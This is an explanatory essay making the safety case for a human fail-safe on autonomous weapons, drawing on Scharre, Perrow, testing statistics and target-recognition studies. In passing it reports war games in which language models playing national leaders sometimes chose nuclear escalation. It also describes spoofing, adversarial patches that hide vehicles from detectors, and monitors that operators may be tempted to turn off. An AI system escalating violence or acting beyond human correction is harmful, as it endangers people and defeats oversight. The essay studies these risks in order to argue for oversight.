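# Unpredictable failure of fully autonomous weapons and the case for a human fail-safe

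## What is the argument for keeping a human fail-safe?

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets while no person can supervise it and step in. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of that discussion is about law and morality, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when it cannot. Supporters of a human fail-safe make a separate argument about safety. They accept that these weapons may work well most of the time, but argue that the weapons will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw and that such a failure could do far more harm than one human mistake. They conclude that a person should stay in the system, able to judge an attack and stop the weapon.

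Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon policy analyst, has done much to develop this argument. He compares the danger to a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, and the part on failure in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, is titled "Runaway Gun". According to the US Army manual for the Browning .50-calibre machine gun, hosted by The Black Vault, the fault comes from small mechanical defects, such as a bent trigger lever or a jammed side-plate trigger. The crew's drill is to keep the gun on the target, twist the ammunition belt to jam the gun, leave the cover shut, and wait five minutes in case a round in the hot barrel goes off by itself. *Gun Maintenance*, a military training manual, gives the same remedy and specifies twisting the belt at the feed slot.

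The drill works because the crew is beside the gun. They hear at once that it has not stopped and can reach the belt, and jamming the belt does not depend on the part that broke. The gun also stays pointed where they aimed it, so the extra rounds mostly go where the first ones went. Without the crew, and with a gun that picks its own targets, little except the length of the belt would limit the damage. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) describes the extreme case as a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, possibly over a wide area.

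### In, on and out of the loop

People can keep three kinds of control over an autonomous system, which differ in what a person can still do once the system is running.

- Semi-autonomous, or human in the loop: the machine performs a task and then waits for a person's approval before it continues. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. One example is the American HARM, a missile against radars. A pilot picks out an enemy radar and launches, and the missile homes in on that radar during a flight of about four and a half minutes.
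- Supervised autonomous, or human on the loop: the machine carries on unless a person watching it intervenes. The Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles, has a mode of this kind. As Scharre (2018) explained in a talk on *Army of None*, it then fires on its own at any incoming threat with a certain altitude, speed and radar signature. At least 30 countries have defensive systems with such modes.
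- Fully autonomous, or human out of the loop: nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. The Israeli Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area for radars, and dive into one that it finds. Whoever launches it needs to know only roughly where enemy radars may be.

Nobody controls a HARM missile or a Harpy after launch, but only the Harpy counts as fully autonomous. The HARM is semi-autonomous because a person chose the particular radar it attacks, it has little time or room to find another, and the next launch needs a new decision. The Harpy's operator makes one decision about a whole area.

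Sources draw these lines in different places. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so poor compared with the machine's. On that view, the difference between on and out of the loop is a matter of degree. Scharre partly agrees. He gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel offers an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control". Calling a weapon supervised is therefore not very informative unless we know whether the supervisor could act in time.

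Autonomy in this sense is different from complexity. A thermostat in an empty house is very simple but fully autonomous, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code but is flown by a pilot. People tend to blur the difference by calling simple devices such as mines "automatic" and keeping "autonomous" for machines that learn, however closely anyone watches them. The difference matters because complexity makes a machine's behavior hard to predict, and autonomy makes it hard to correct once it has begun.

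### What counts as a failure

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. This covers much more than breakdowns. A weapon can run exactly as programmed and still fail if it meets a situation that its programmers did not have in mind. During a crisis, for example, an autonomous drone might attack an enemy target that would be legitimate in war, and so escalate a conflict that its commander was trying to contain. A weapon can also fail without firing. Scharre, who credits the point to John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares an armed machine that ignores commands to a mad guard dog, because its mere presence would hamper friendly forces, much as a minefield does. Under this definition, a weapon that carries out a criminal order as its operator intends has not failed.

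UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopts a similar definition from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, under which a system fails when it loses its intended functionality or cannot perform "as intended or designed". The department lists causes including coding errors, human error, jamming, cyber attack and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. UNIDIR reserves the word "accident" for failures that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that harm people at a time or place nobody intended.

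Effective control, on Scharre's account, has two conditions:

1. The operator can accurately predict how the system will behave in the environment where they use it, including the conditions under which it will fail. They can then keep it out of situations that it cannot handle.
2. The operator can take corrective action when the system departs from their intentions.

The ability to predict a weapon's behavior and the ability to correct it can each make up for some weakness in the other. Perfect prediction would make correction unnecessary, while an operator who can stop the weapon within a second can tolerate a good deal of unexpected behavior. Whoever launches a fully autonomous weapon gives up the ability to correct it while it runs, so safety then rests mainly on prediction. If the prediction is wrong, damage can keep mounting until a person corrects the weapon or it stops operating,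 so the total harm depends heavily on how long that takes.

### From the Pentagon to Geneva

The US Defense Department addressed this worry in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Scharre, who contributed much to the argument for a human fail-safe, led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the Future of Life Institute.

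Borrie approached the same problem through the study of industrial and technological disasters. At a UNIDIR event in New York in October 2014, he spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems and their implications for "meaningful human control". This is a disputed standard for how much understanding, judgement and power to intervene people must keep over the use of force. Six months later, Scharre published a short version of his case in Defense One, titled *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He wrote that autonomous weapons could perform perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time and still fail quite badly in the few remaining instances. He proposed "human circuit breakers", modelled on the trading halts that regulators introduced after the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes.

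Scharre published the full report in February 2016, thanking Borrie for his comments. In April both men took part in an expert meeting convened by UNIDIR, which drew on the discussion for its own paper on accidents. In that paper, UNIDIR complained that diplomats had concentrated on who would be responsible for unlawful attacks and had neglected the wider range of ways such weapons could go wrong. *Army of None* then brought the argument to general readers. Opponents of the weapons took up its central image, the runaway gun. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) uses it to illustrate how an algorithm's errors could far exceed those of individual soldiers in scale and speed. The subject was still in the news in August 2026, when CNN interviewed Scharre about fully autonomous weapons. His think tank listed the interview as *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons*.

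### The argument in steps

Scharre assumes for the sake of argument that the weapon can do its basic job under most conditions and within the laws of war. He calls this assumption contestable but thinks it already holds in limited situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present and the operators tightly restrict the weapon in time and space. He also sets aside the legal and moral questions of responsibility. He examines what makes human control effective and leaves the question of what makes it meaningful to others.

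This is therefore a safety argument, and it is narrower than the arguments most campaigners make. It does not address the view that it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill. To answer the safety argument, someone who expects machines to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do must also explain what will happen when one of those machines malfunctions.

Scharre does not number his steps. Set out as premises and a conclusion, with the point about moral judgement included, the argument runs as follows:

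1. Designers, testers and operators cannot foresee every way in which a complex weapon will fail.
2. When nobody can intervene, an unforeseen failure can do far more damage than the same failure in a weapon that a person controls.
3. A person who can intervene can limit that damage, and can also judge whether an attack is right in the circumstances.
4. No other safeguard does this as well.
5. Militaries should therefore keep a person in the system unless the military need to do without one is very great.

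Premise 1 is about what people can know in advance, so it can hold even if failures are rare. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. The theory of accidents in complex systems, the limits of software testing, and the behaviour of learning systems in conditions unlike those of their training all bear on this premise. How far it applies depends on the weapon's complexity. Scharre thinks the risk from extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings.

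Premise 2 compares two weapons that have the same sensor and targeting algorithm but differ in whether a person approves each attack. This is a better test than comparing machines with soldiers, because it isolates what the person contributes. How much that is depends on physical facts such as ammunition, range and speed, and on how many identical weapons share the same flaw.

Premise 3 combines two separate claims, that a person can limit the damage from a failing weapon and that a person can exercise moral judgement. A person may be able to halt a failing weapon without any special moral insight, and excellent judgement doesn't help if the operator has no time to use it. Scharre treats the moral agent and the fail-safe as separate roles. Strictly, the safety argument depends only on the claim about limiting damage. Moral judgement becomes relevant when the weapon works as designed but the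 attack would still be wrong, and here Scharre partly returns to questions he had set aside.

The evidence on this premise is mixed and comes largely from systems that people were supervising. It includes the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Soviet warning system that reported a false missile attack in 1983, and research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' workload and left them struggling to understand what the system was doing. It concludes that human-machine teams would probably not be enough, on their own, to prevent lethal accidents. Scharre had made the weaker claim that a fail-safe limits the damage once a failure has begun, so a person who misses the first wrong attack may still prevent the next. UNIDIR's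 objection is stronger for systems too fast for anyone to follow. Scharre raised that danger himself in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he asked whether machines could escalate a "flash war" before people could bring it under control.

Scharre defends premise 4 least fully. He argues in detail that better design, testing and training make failures rarer but do not eliminate them. He says less about limits that take effect after a failure has begun and need no person, such as a timer, a geographical boundary or a small magazine. If such limits contained the damage as well as a person could, the safety case for keeping the person would be much weaker.

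Scharre raised a possible objection to the fail-safe in 2015, using self-driving cars as an example. Suppose the cars cut road deaths by 90 per cent, but a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. If autonomous weapons reduced deaths by a similar amount, and keeping a person in the system meant losing much of that reduction, the fail-safe could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Scharre's answer is that militaries can have both, using automation for precision and a person to handle the unexpected.

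The argument supports a presumption in favour of a human fail-safe, with exceptions. Scharre writes that the military necessity "must be quite high" to justify the risk of full autonomy. This is most likely under water or when an enemy is jamming the radio links, because a distant operator may then be unable to approve anything. Even then, he doubts that attacking forces would need full autonomy, because short-range links that resist jamming could let someone in a nearby vehicle authorise each target. UNIDIR was prepared to consider stricter measures, including an outright prohibition, or a moratorium until states agree on how to prevent accidents and verify the standards, with the burden on those who want such weapons to show that they are safe.

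## Why can designers and testers not foresee every failure?

Research on industrial disasters provides the main theoretical support for the first premise, that nobody can foresee every failure of a complex weapon. Charles Perrow, an American organisational theorist, wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He set out his ideas in the article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

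### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow observes that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail, so engineers add safeguards such as alarms, buffers and spare components. These usually work against one failure at a time. In *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, he argues that two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no one anticipated in the design, procedures or training. The combination can get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

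Two properties make a system vulnerable to this:

- Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, it may.
- Tight coupling means that one failure passes quickly to the next. The process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

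A system can be tightly coupled or complex without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can at least understand why it failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expects trouble in systems that are both, and his examples include weapon systems, nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants. He calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of such systems, even if very rare.

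UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of a larger military system that is. It adds that hidden interactions can create feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know exist.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The accident that gave Perrow his theory began with a leaking seal. Scharre retells it from Perrow's book as a guide to how autonomous weapons might fail:

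1. Early on 28 March 1979, moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Automatic safety devices stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps. However, someone had left closed a valve that the emergency water had to pass through, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have revealed this.
3. The reactor overheated, so control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core still gave off heat, and the pressure rose.
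4. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as intended, and then stuck open. Its indicator light did not alert the operators. A third of the water in the core escaped.
5. Another emergency cooling system came on automatically, and the operators started one more.

All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which instruments to trust. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. In the meantime they cut back the high-pressure water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

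Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but nobody had prepared for all four together. Engineers miss such combinations because there are so many. A plant with 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and more than 41 billion possible sets of four. Most of these sets are harmless or practically impossible, but no team can examine them all to find the ones that matter.

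Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes stretch Perrow's theory. Scharre lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among accidents that nobody could wholly prevent, and UNIDIR lists Chernobyl. Perrow denies that either was a system accident in his sense, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided. Similarly, a military that skipped its tests could not call the resulting failure a normal accident. But the argument for a fail-safe requires only that some failures will surprise the people responsible for a weapon, whether or not a better-run organisation would have caught them.

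Perrow also noticed that catastrophes are much rarer than dangerous failures. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None killed people on that scale, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby was different. This is less reassuring for weapons than for chemical plants, because an armed drone carries explosives by design and searches for targets, so fewer things have to go wrong together to cause a catastrophe.

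### Where the surprises come from

Software errors are the most familiar source of unforeseen failures. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would probably do no harm. NASA removed nearly every error from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and the process took teams of engineers a great deal of work. Scharre considers the same process unfeasible for systems with millions of lines.

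Interactions between parts are harder to test than the parts themselves. In 2015 the US Air Force's chief scientist warned that autonomy software has too many possible states and combinations of states to test them all. If a weapon's behaviour depended on just 50 true-or-false conditions, they could combine in about 1.1 quadrillion ways. A computer that tested a million combinations every second would need almost 36 years to finish.

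A system may encounter conditions in its environment that its testers never tried. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre takes this account from a remark that Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force general, made on CNN in February 2007, so it has little technical detail.

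A system's surroundings can also defeat several safeguards at once. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had prepared for earthquakes, floods and power loss. In 2011 the reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, and the backup generators started. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several safeguards that had looked independent.

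Weapons also face enemies who want them to fail, a problem power stations are mostly spared. An enemy may break into the software or feed the sensors false data (spoofing). Scharre also describes "behavioral hacking", in which an opponent learns how a system reacts and then provokes that reaction. Designers want the weapon to behave predictably so that its operators can control it, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can exploit it. A soldier ordered over the radio to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a trick, but a machine will detect the trick only if its programmers anticipated it.

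Autonomous weapons may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, and Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding to describe complex autonomous systems as simply unpredictable. However, people often do not know in which conditions a system will stop being safe. The F-22's computers presumably behaved as expected on every flight until the aircraft reached the date line. The more complex the weapon and its surroundings, the more likely its operators are to learn of unsafe conditions only when the weapon encounters them.

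### Learned target recognition

The boundary is especially hard to find for weapons that recognise targets by machine learning, because nobody writes down the rules. Developers train a neural network on labelled images, adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs match the labels. They cannot tell from reading those values how the network will classify an unfamiliar image.

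In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look to people like static or wavy lines, but that image-recognition networks classified as animals or everyday objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those networks are now obsolete, and the researchers had designed the images to fool them. But Scharre argued from the result that a commander cannot predict such errors by imagining what might confuse a soldier, because they are unlike any that a person would make.

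A recogniser can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested the system and those in which people use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms, which we can write in terms of an input x, such as an image, and its correct label y, such as "tank":

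- In a covariate shift, the inputs change, so p(x) is different. An example is a network that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- In a label shift, the mix of labels p(y) changes, while the objects under each label look the same as before.
- In a concept shift, the images stay the same but the right label changes, so p(y|x) is different. A tank whose crew has just surrendered may look exactly as it did a minute earlier.

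Label shift, a change in how common each kind of object is, can make most of a recogniser's alarms false even if its error rates are the same as in testing. Suppose that it detects 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If half the vehicles in the test are tanks, about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct, and the rest are for civilian vehicles.

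*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, published by a group of European companies and research institutes (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much unfamiliar imagery can affect object detectors. The group tested eight families of detectors, which had learned from civilian images, on new military footage. Because the footage was never public, no developer could have used it in training. Its 3,316 frames came from 80 videos, filmed from drones at a military site in France and from the ground near a test facility in Norway, with snow, rain, trees and vehicles such as T-72 tanks. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without telling a tank from a car.

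The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. A detection counted if the box drawn around an object overlapped enough with the correct one. The best overall score was 29.3. On a stricter version of the measure, every unmodified detector scored at least 58 on people who appeared large in the image, but none scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one detector's score on the aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on the ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9.

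These numbers do not measure the accuracy of a fielded weapon, because a competent manufacturer would train on military images, as Liezenga and colleagues recommend. They also note that some low scores came from trivial disagreements, such as when the correct box included a tank's gun barrel and the detector's box did not. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. But it does show that a detector that does well on familiar pictures can do poorly on unfamiliar ones. War keeps producing unfamiliar scenes as armies move to new terrain, paint or cover their vehicles, and bring in new models.

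Designers may not be able to identify the most robust detector in advance, and a larger detector is not dependably more robust. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of finding landmines from drones and ground robots, the ranking of the detectors changed when the researchers tested them in conditions unlike those in the training images, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues, however, found that bigger models scored higher on their military footage, so size may help in some cases. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even large models built specifically for remote sensing imagery performed well under some kinds of shift and poorly under others.

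Radar avoids some of the problems of cameras but has its own. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, a robust system must cope with targets that change their pose or move their parts, noise and obstacles that degrade the image, and enemies who may jam the radar or deliberately disturb the recogniser.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used printed patterns outdoors to try to hide a car from an overhead detector. In computer tests, the most effective arrangement reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by about 86 per cent on average. Outdoors, a different arrangement worked best, and the detector's confidence fell to between a fifth and a third of its normal level. The test favoured the attackers, who had full knowledge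 of a fairly old detector, so a real enemy might do less well. The change in ranking suggests that a weapon that resists a deception in computer tests may not resist it outdoors.

The failures that matter most for the safety argument, however, are false alarms, in which the weapon mistakes a bus or a friendly vehicle for a target. A pattern that hides a vehicle makes the weapon miss a target, which is not an unintended engagement. Average precision combines both kinds of error in a single score, so we cannot tell from low scores like those Liezenga and colleagues report how many wrong attacks to expect. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the weapon attack only when the recogniser's confidence is very high, but the fooling images show that high confidence is itself unreliable when the input is strange enough.

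### How many trials would be enough?

Testers could answer all this by measuring the failure rate directly. The mathematics is simple but discouraging. Let p be the probability that the weapon makes a serious error in one encounter, and suppose that it meets n objects, each independently of the others. The expected number of failures is np. The chance of getting through all n encounters without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, a weapon that is right 99.99 per cent of the time gives these results:

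| Encounters (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically certain |

A million encounters is a realistic number in a large war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. The invasion of Iraq involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, and the board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very low error rate can lead to deaths.

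The same formula shows how much testing a low rate requires. Suppose the testers want 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, and that the weapon passes every trial. They need enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,960.

To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is 3 divided by the rate they want to rule out, so a limit of one in a million takes three million trials. If the weapon fails once, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. If the engineers then change the software to correct the fault, the earlier trials may not fully apply to the new version.

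No military will fire 30,000 expensive missiles to test them. It can test the recogniser more cheaply on recorded images or in a simulator, but those trials are good evidence only if they are independent and resemble war. A simulator may produce 30,000 runs without a failure that all share one mistaken assumption about how snow looks on infrared. Or suppose a weapon fails only in one unusual kind of weather, which accounts for 1 per cent of encounters in war, and fails one time in ten in that weather. Its failure rate in war is 1 in 1,000, but if that weather never occurs on the test range, testers will see no failures however many trials they run.

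Reweighting test results can correct some of this bias. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) tracks how conditions in road tests of self-driving vehicles changed from week to week, such as when routes had more U-turns or large vehicles cut in more often. The researchers gave more weight to earlier tests that resembled the later conditions, which brought their estimates within 1 per cent of the true later values. Militaries could do something similar if they knew what conditions to expect, but reweighting cannot provide evidence about conditions that never occurred in the trials.

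The calculation is even less reliable against an enemy, because p is no longer a fixed property of the weapon. Accidents happen more or less at random, but an enemy looks for the rare situation that triggers a failure and then reproduces it as often as possible. A flaw that chance would expose once in a million encounters could appear in every encounter after the enemy finds it.

When there are too few trials to establish the risk of failure, people have to rely on judgement, and their estimates can differ enormously. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster of 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the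 lower ones. He observed that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The flight record could not have settled the disagreement. NASA had flown 24 missions before the disaster without losing a shuttle. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 per cent, so the record fitted their estimate almost as well as it fitted management's. Feynman also criticised managers for treating the safe return of earlier flights with damaged rubber seals as evidence that the seals were safe. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A commander who hears that an autonomous weapon fails once in 100,000 uses should therefore ask how many realistic trials that figure is based on.

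### Organisations with very few accidents

The most direct reply to Perrow is that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with hardly any serious accidents. Researchers have studied these "high-reliability organisations" on two aircraft carriers and in US air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. They attribute the good records to training, learning from mistakes, redundancy and a commitment to safety at every level. If militaries handled autonomous weapons with the same care, they might find the dangerous failures before the enemy or the public did.

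The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is probably the best example in support of this view. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The programme concentrates on keeping water out of the hull and bringing the boat to the surface if flooding starts. The Navy requires documentary evidence of the material, workmanship and tests for every critical part, and separate safety officials can withhold certification even when the schedule is tight.

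SUBSAFE is strong evidence that an organisation can make a lethal hazard very rare, and it gives us reason to doubt that serious accidents with complex military machines are bound to be frequent. Its methods would also improve the manufacture of autonomous weapons. But flooding is a single, well-understood danger that does not adapt to precautions as an enemy does. Engineers can calculate the pressure on a weld at a given depth, but they have no comparable way to calculate what a neural network will do when it encounters a vehicle it has never seen. SUBSAFE's record also comes from submarines with trained crews on board who can respond to leaks.

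Three engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dulac, Marais and Leveson, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the organisations studied in the high-reliability research are not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so their success does not refute him. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The researchers watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather and safety rarely conflicted with other goals. In war, speed and the success of the operation compete with safety. The high-reliability researchers described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, but Dulac and colleagues reply that people lack this knowledge in the hard cases.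 The space shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and over 3,000 of them flew on waivers that allowed a launch before engineers had fully resolved a potential problem.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on the US nuclear defence system, which had every reason to be careful. He examined its accidents and near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than the other of the two theories. As Perrow summarises the findings, the interests of competing groups made training ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to production pressures and "macho" values. Sagan later argued that redundancy and added safety devices may do more harm than good. Perrow is not a neutral source, because the book supports his theory, and a defender of the organisations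 could answer that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Still, the near misses are evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe is enough to make a military learn.

### The case for better verification

Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow, who they think was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, loosen the links between its parts, or add interlocks that physically prevent a dangerous action. By analysing hazards carefully, they can rule out whole classes of accident without predicting each one. A drone, for example, might have no connection between its recogniser and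 its trigger until it enters a defined area.

The same engineers point out that nobody has to predict every cause of a shipwreck to provide lifeboats. This supports the case for a fail-safe, because a safeguard that limits damage can work even when nobody foresaw the cause. The comparison doesn't settle whether the fail-safe has to be a person.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Brian Hall (2017), a retired US Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, calls for more modelling, simulation and experiments in fast and disorderly conditions. He separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it operates as intended. Every American joint weapon must pass safety reviews, which begin before full engineering development, and Hall thinks that with minor changes these reviews can make balanced autonomous capabilities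 fit for use. Yet he concedes that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary.

Formal verification is the most direct answer to the problem of too many states. Engineers prove mathematically that the software satisfies a written specification in every state, so they do not have to test the combinations one by one. They can prove, for example, that the firing circuit never closes while the safety switch is on. However, the proof covers only what is in the specification. Engineers can prove that a weapon fires only when the recogniser reports a tank, but they cannot write a complete mathematical description of what a tank looks like in every season, state of repair and disguise. They also have to think of a hazard before they can specify its absence, so a proof would not have prevented the F-22's computer failure at the International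 Date Line if the specification had omitted the date line.

Methods for verifying learned systems are still immature. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw a comparison with nuclear missile inspections, where experts could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet designs by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They argue that AI has no comparable method for revealing a harmful outcome before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept. They also cite war games in which language models played national leaders. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear escalation, sometimes with little warning. Those models were several generations old and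 were not controlling weapons, but the experiments illustrate how a short test can miss rare and extreme behaviour.

Since developers cannot test for every condition in advance, some researchers propose monitoring for unfamiliar conditions during use. A monitor compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* evaluates how quickly such monitors detect a change as well as whether they detect it, because a late warning may be useless. A weapon could respond to the alarm by holding its fire, which would prevent some unforeseen failures even without human supervision. But the monitor can also make mistakes. It may raise no alarm when a scene looks familiar but calls for a different decision, as with the tank crew that has surrendered. If it is too sensitive, the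 weapon will not fire whenever the battlefield looks unusual, and its users will be tempted to turn the monitor off.

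## How much damage could one failure do before it is stopped?

Designers and testers will miss some failures, so it matters how much damage a weapon could do after it fails and before a person can correct it. Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential. It rises with the harm per attack, the speed of attacks, the time to correction, the ammunition on board and the weapon's range. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

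### Counting the wrong attacks

Most of these quantities fit into a simple formula. Let N be the number of weapons that share a fault, A the number of attacks each has ammunition for, r the number of attacks each makes per minute, and t the number of minutes until someone stops them. Then

wrong attacks = N × min(A, r × t),

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. Multiplying the result by the average harm per attack gives the total damage.

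Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 failing weapons carry 20 shots each and make one wrong attack every 30 seconds. If someone stops them after two minutes, each has made four wrong attacks, for a total of 200. If nobody stops them, each fires all 20 shots, for a total of 1,000. Each minute of delay adds 100 wrong attacks for the first ten minutes. Stopping them later than that prevents no attacks, because they have no shots left.

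The second premise of the safety argument is that a failure does far more damage when nobody can intervene. This premise is therefore strongest for weapons with enough ammunition to keep firing for longer than a person needs to stop them. In the example, the person reduces the damage by a factor of five. If each weapon had only two shots, it would fire both within a minute, and a person who needed two minutes to stop it could not prevent any damage.

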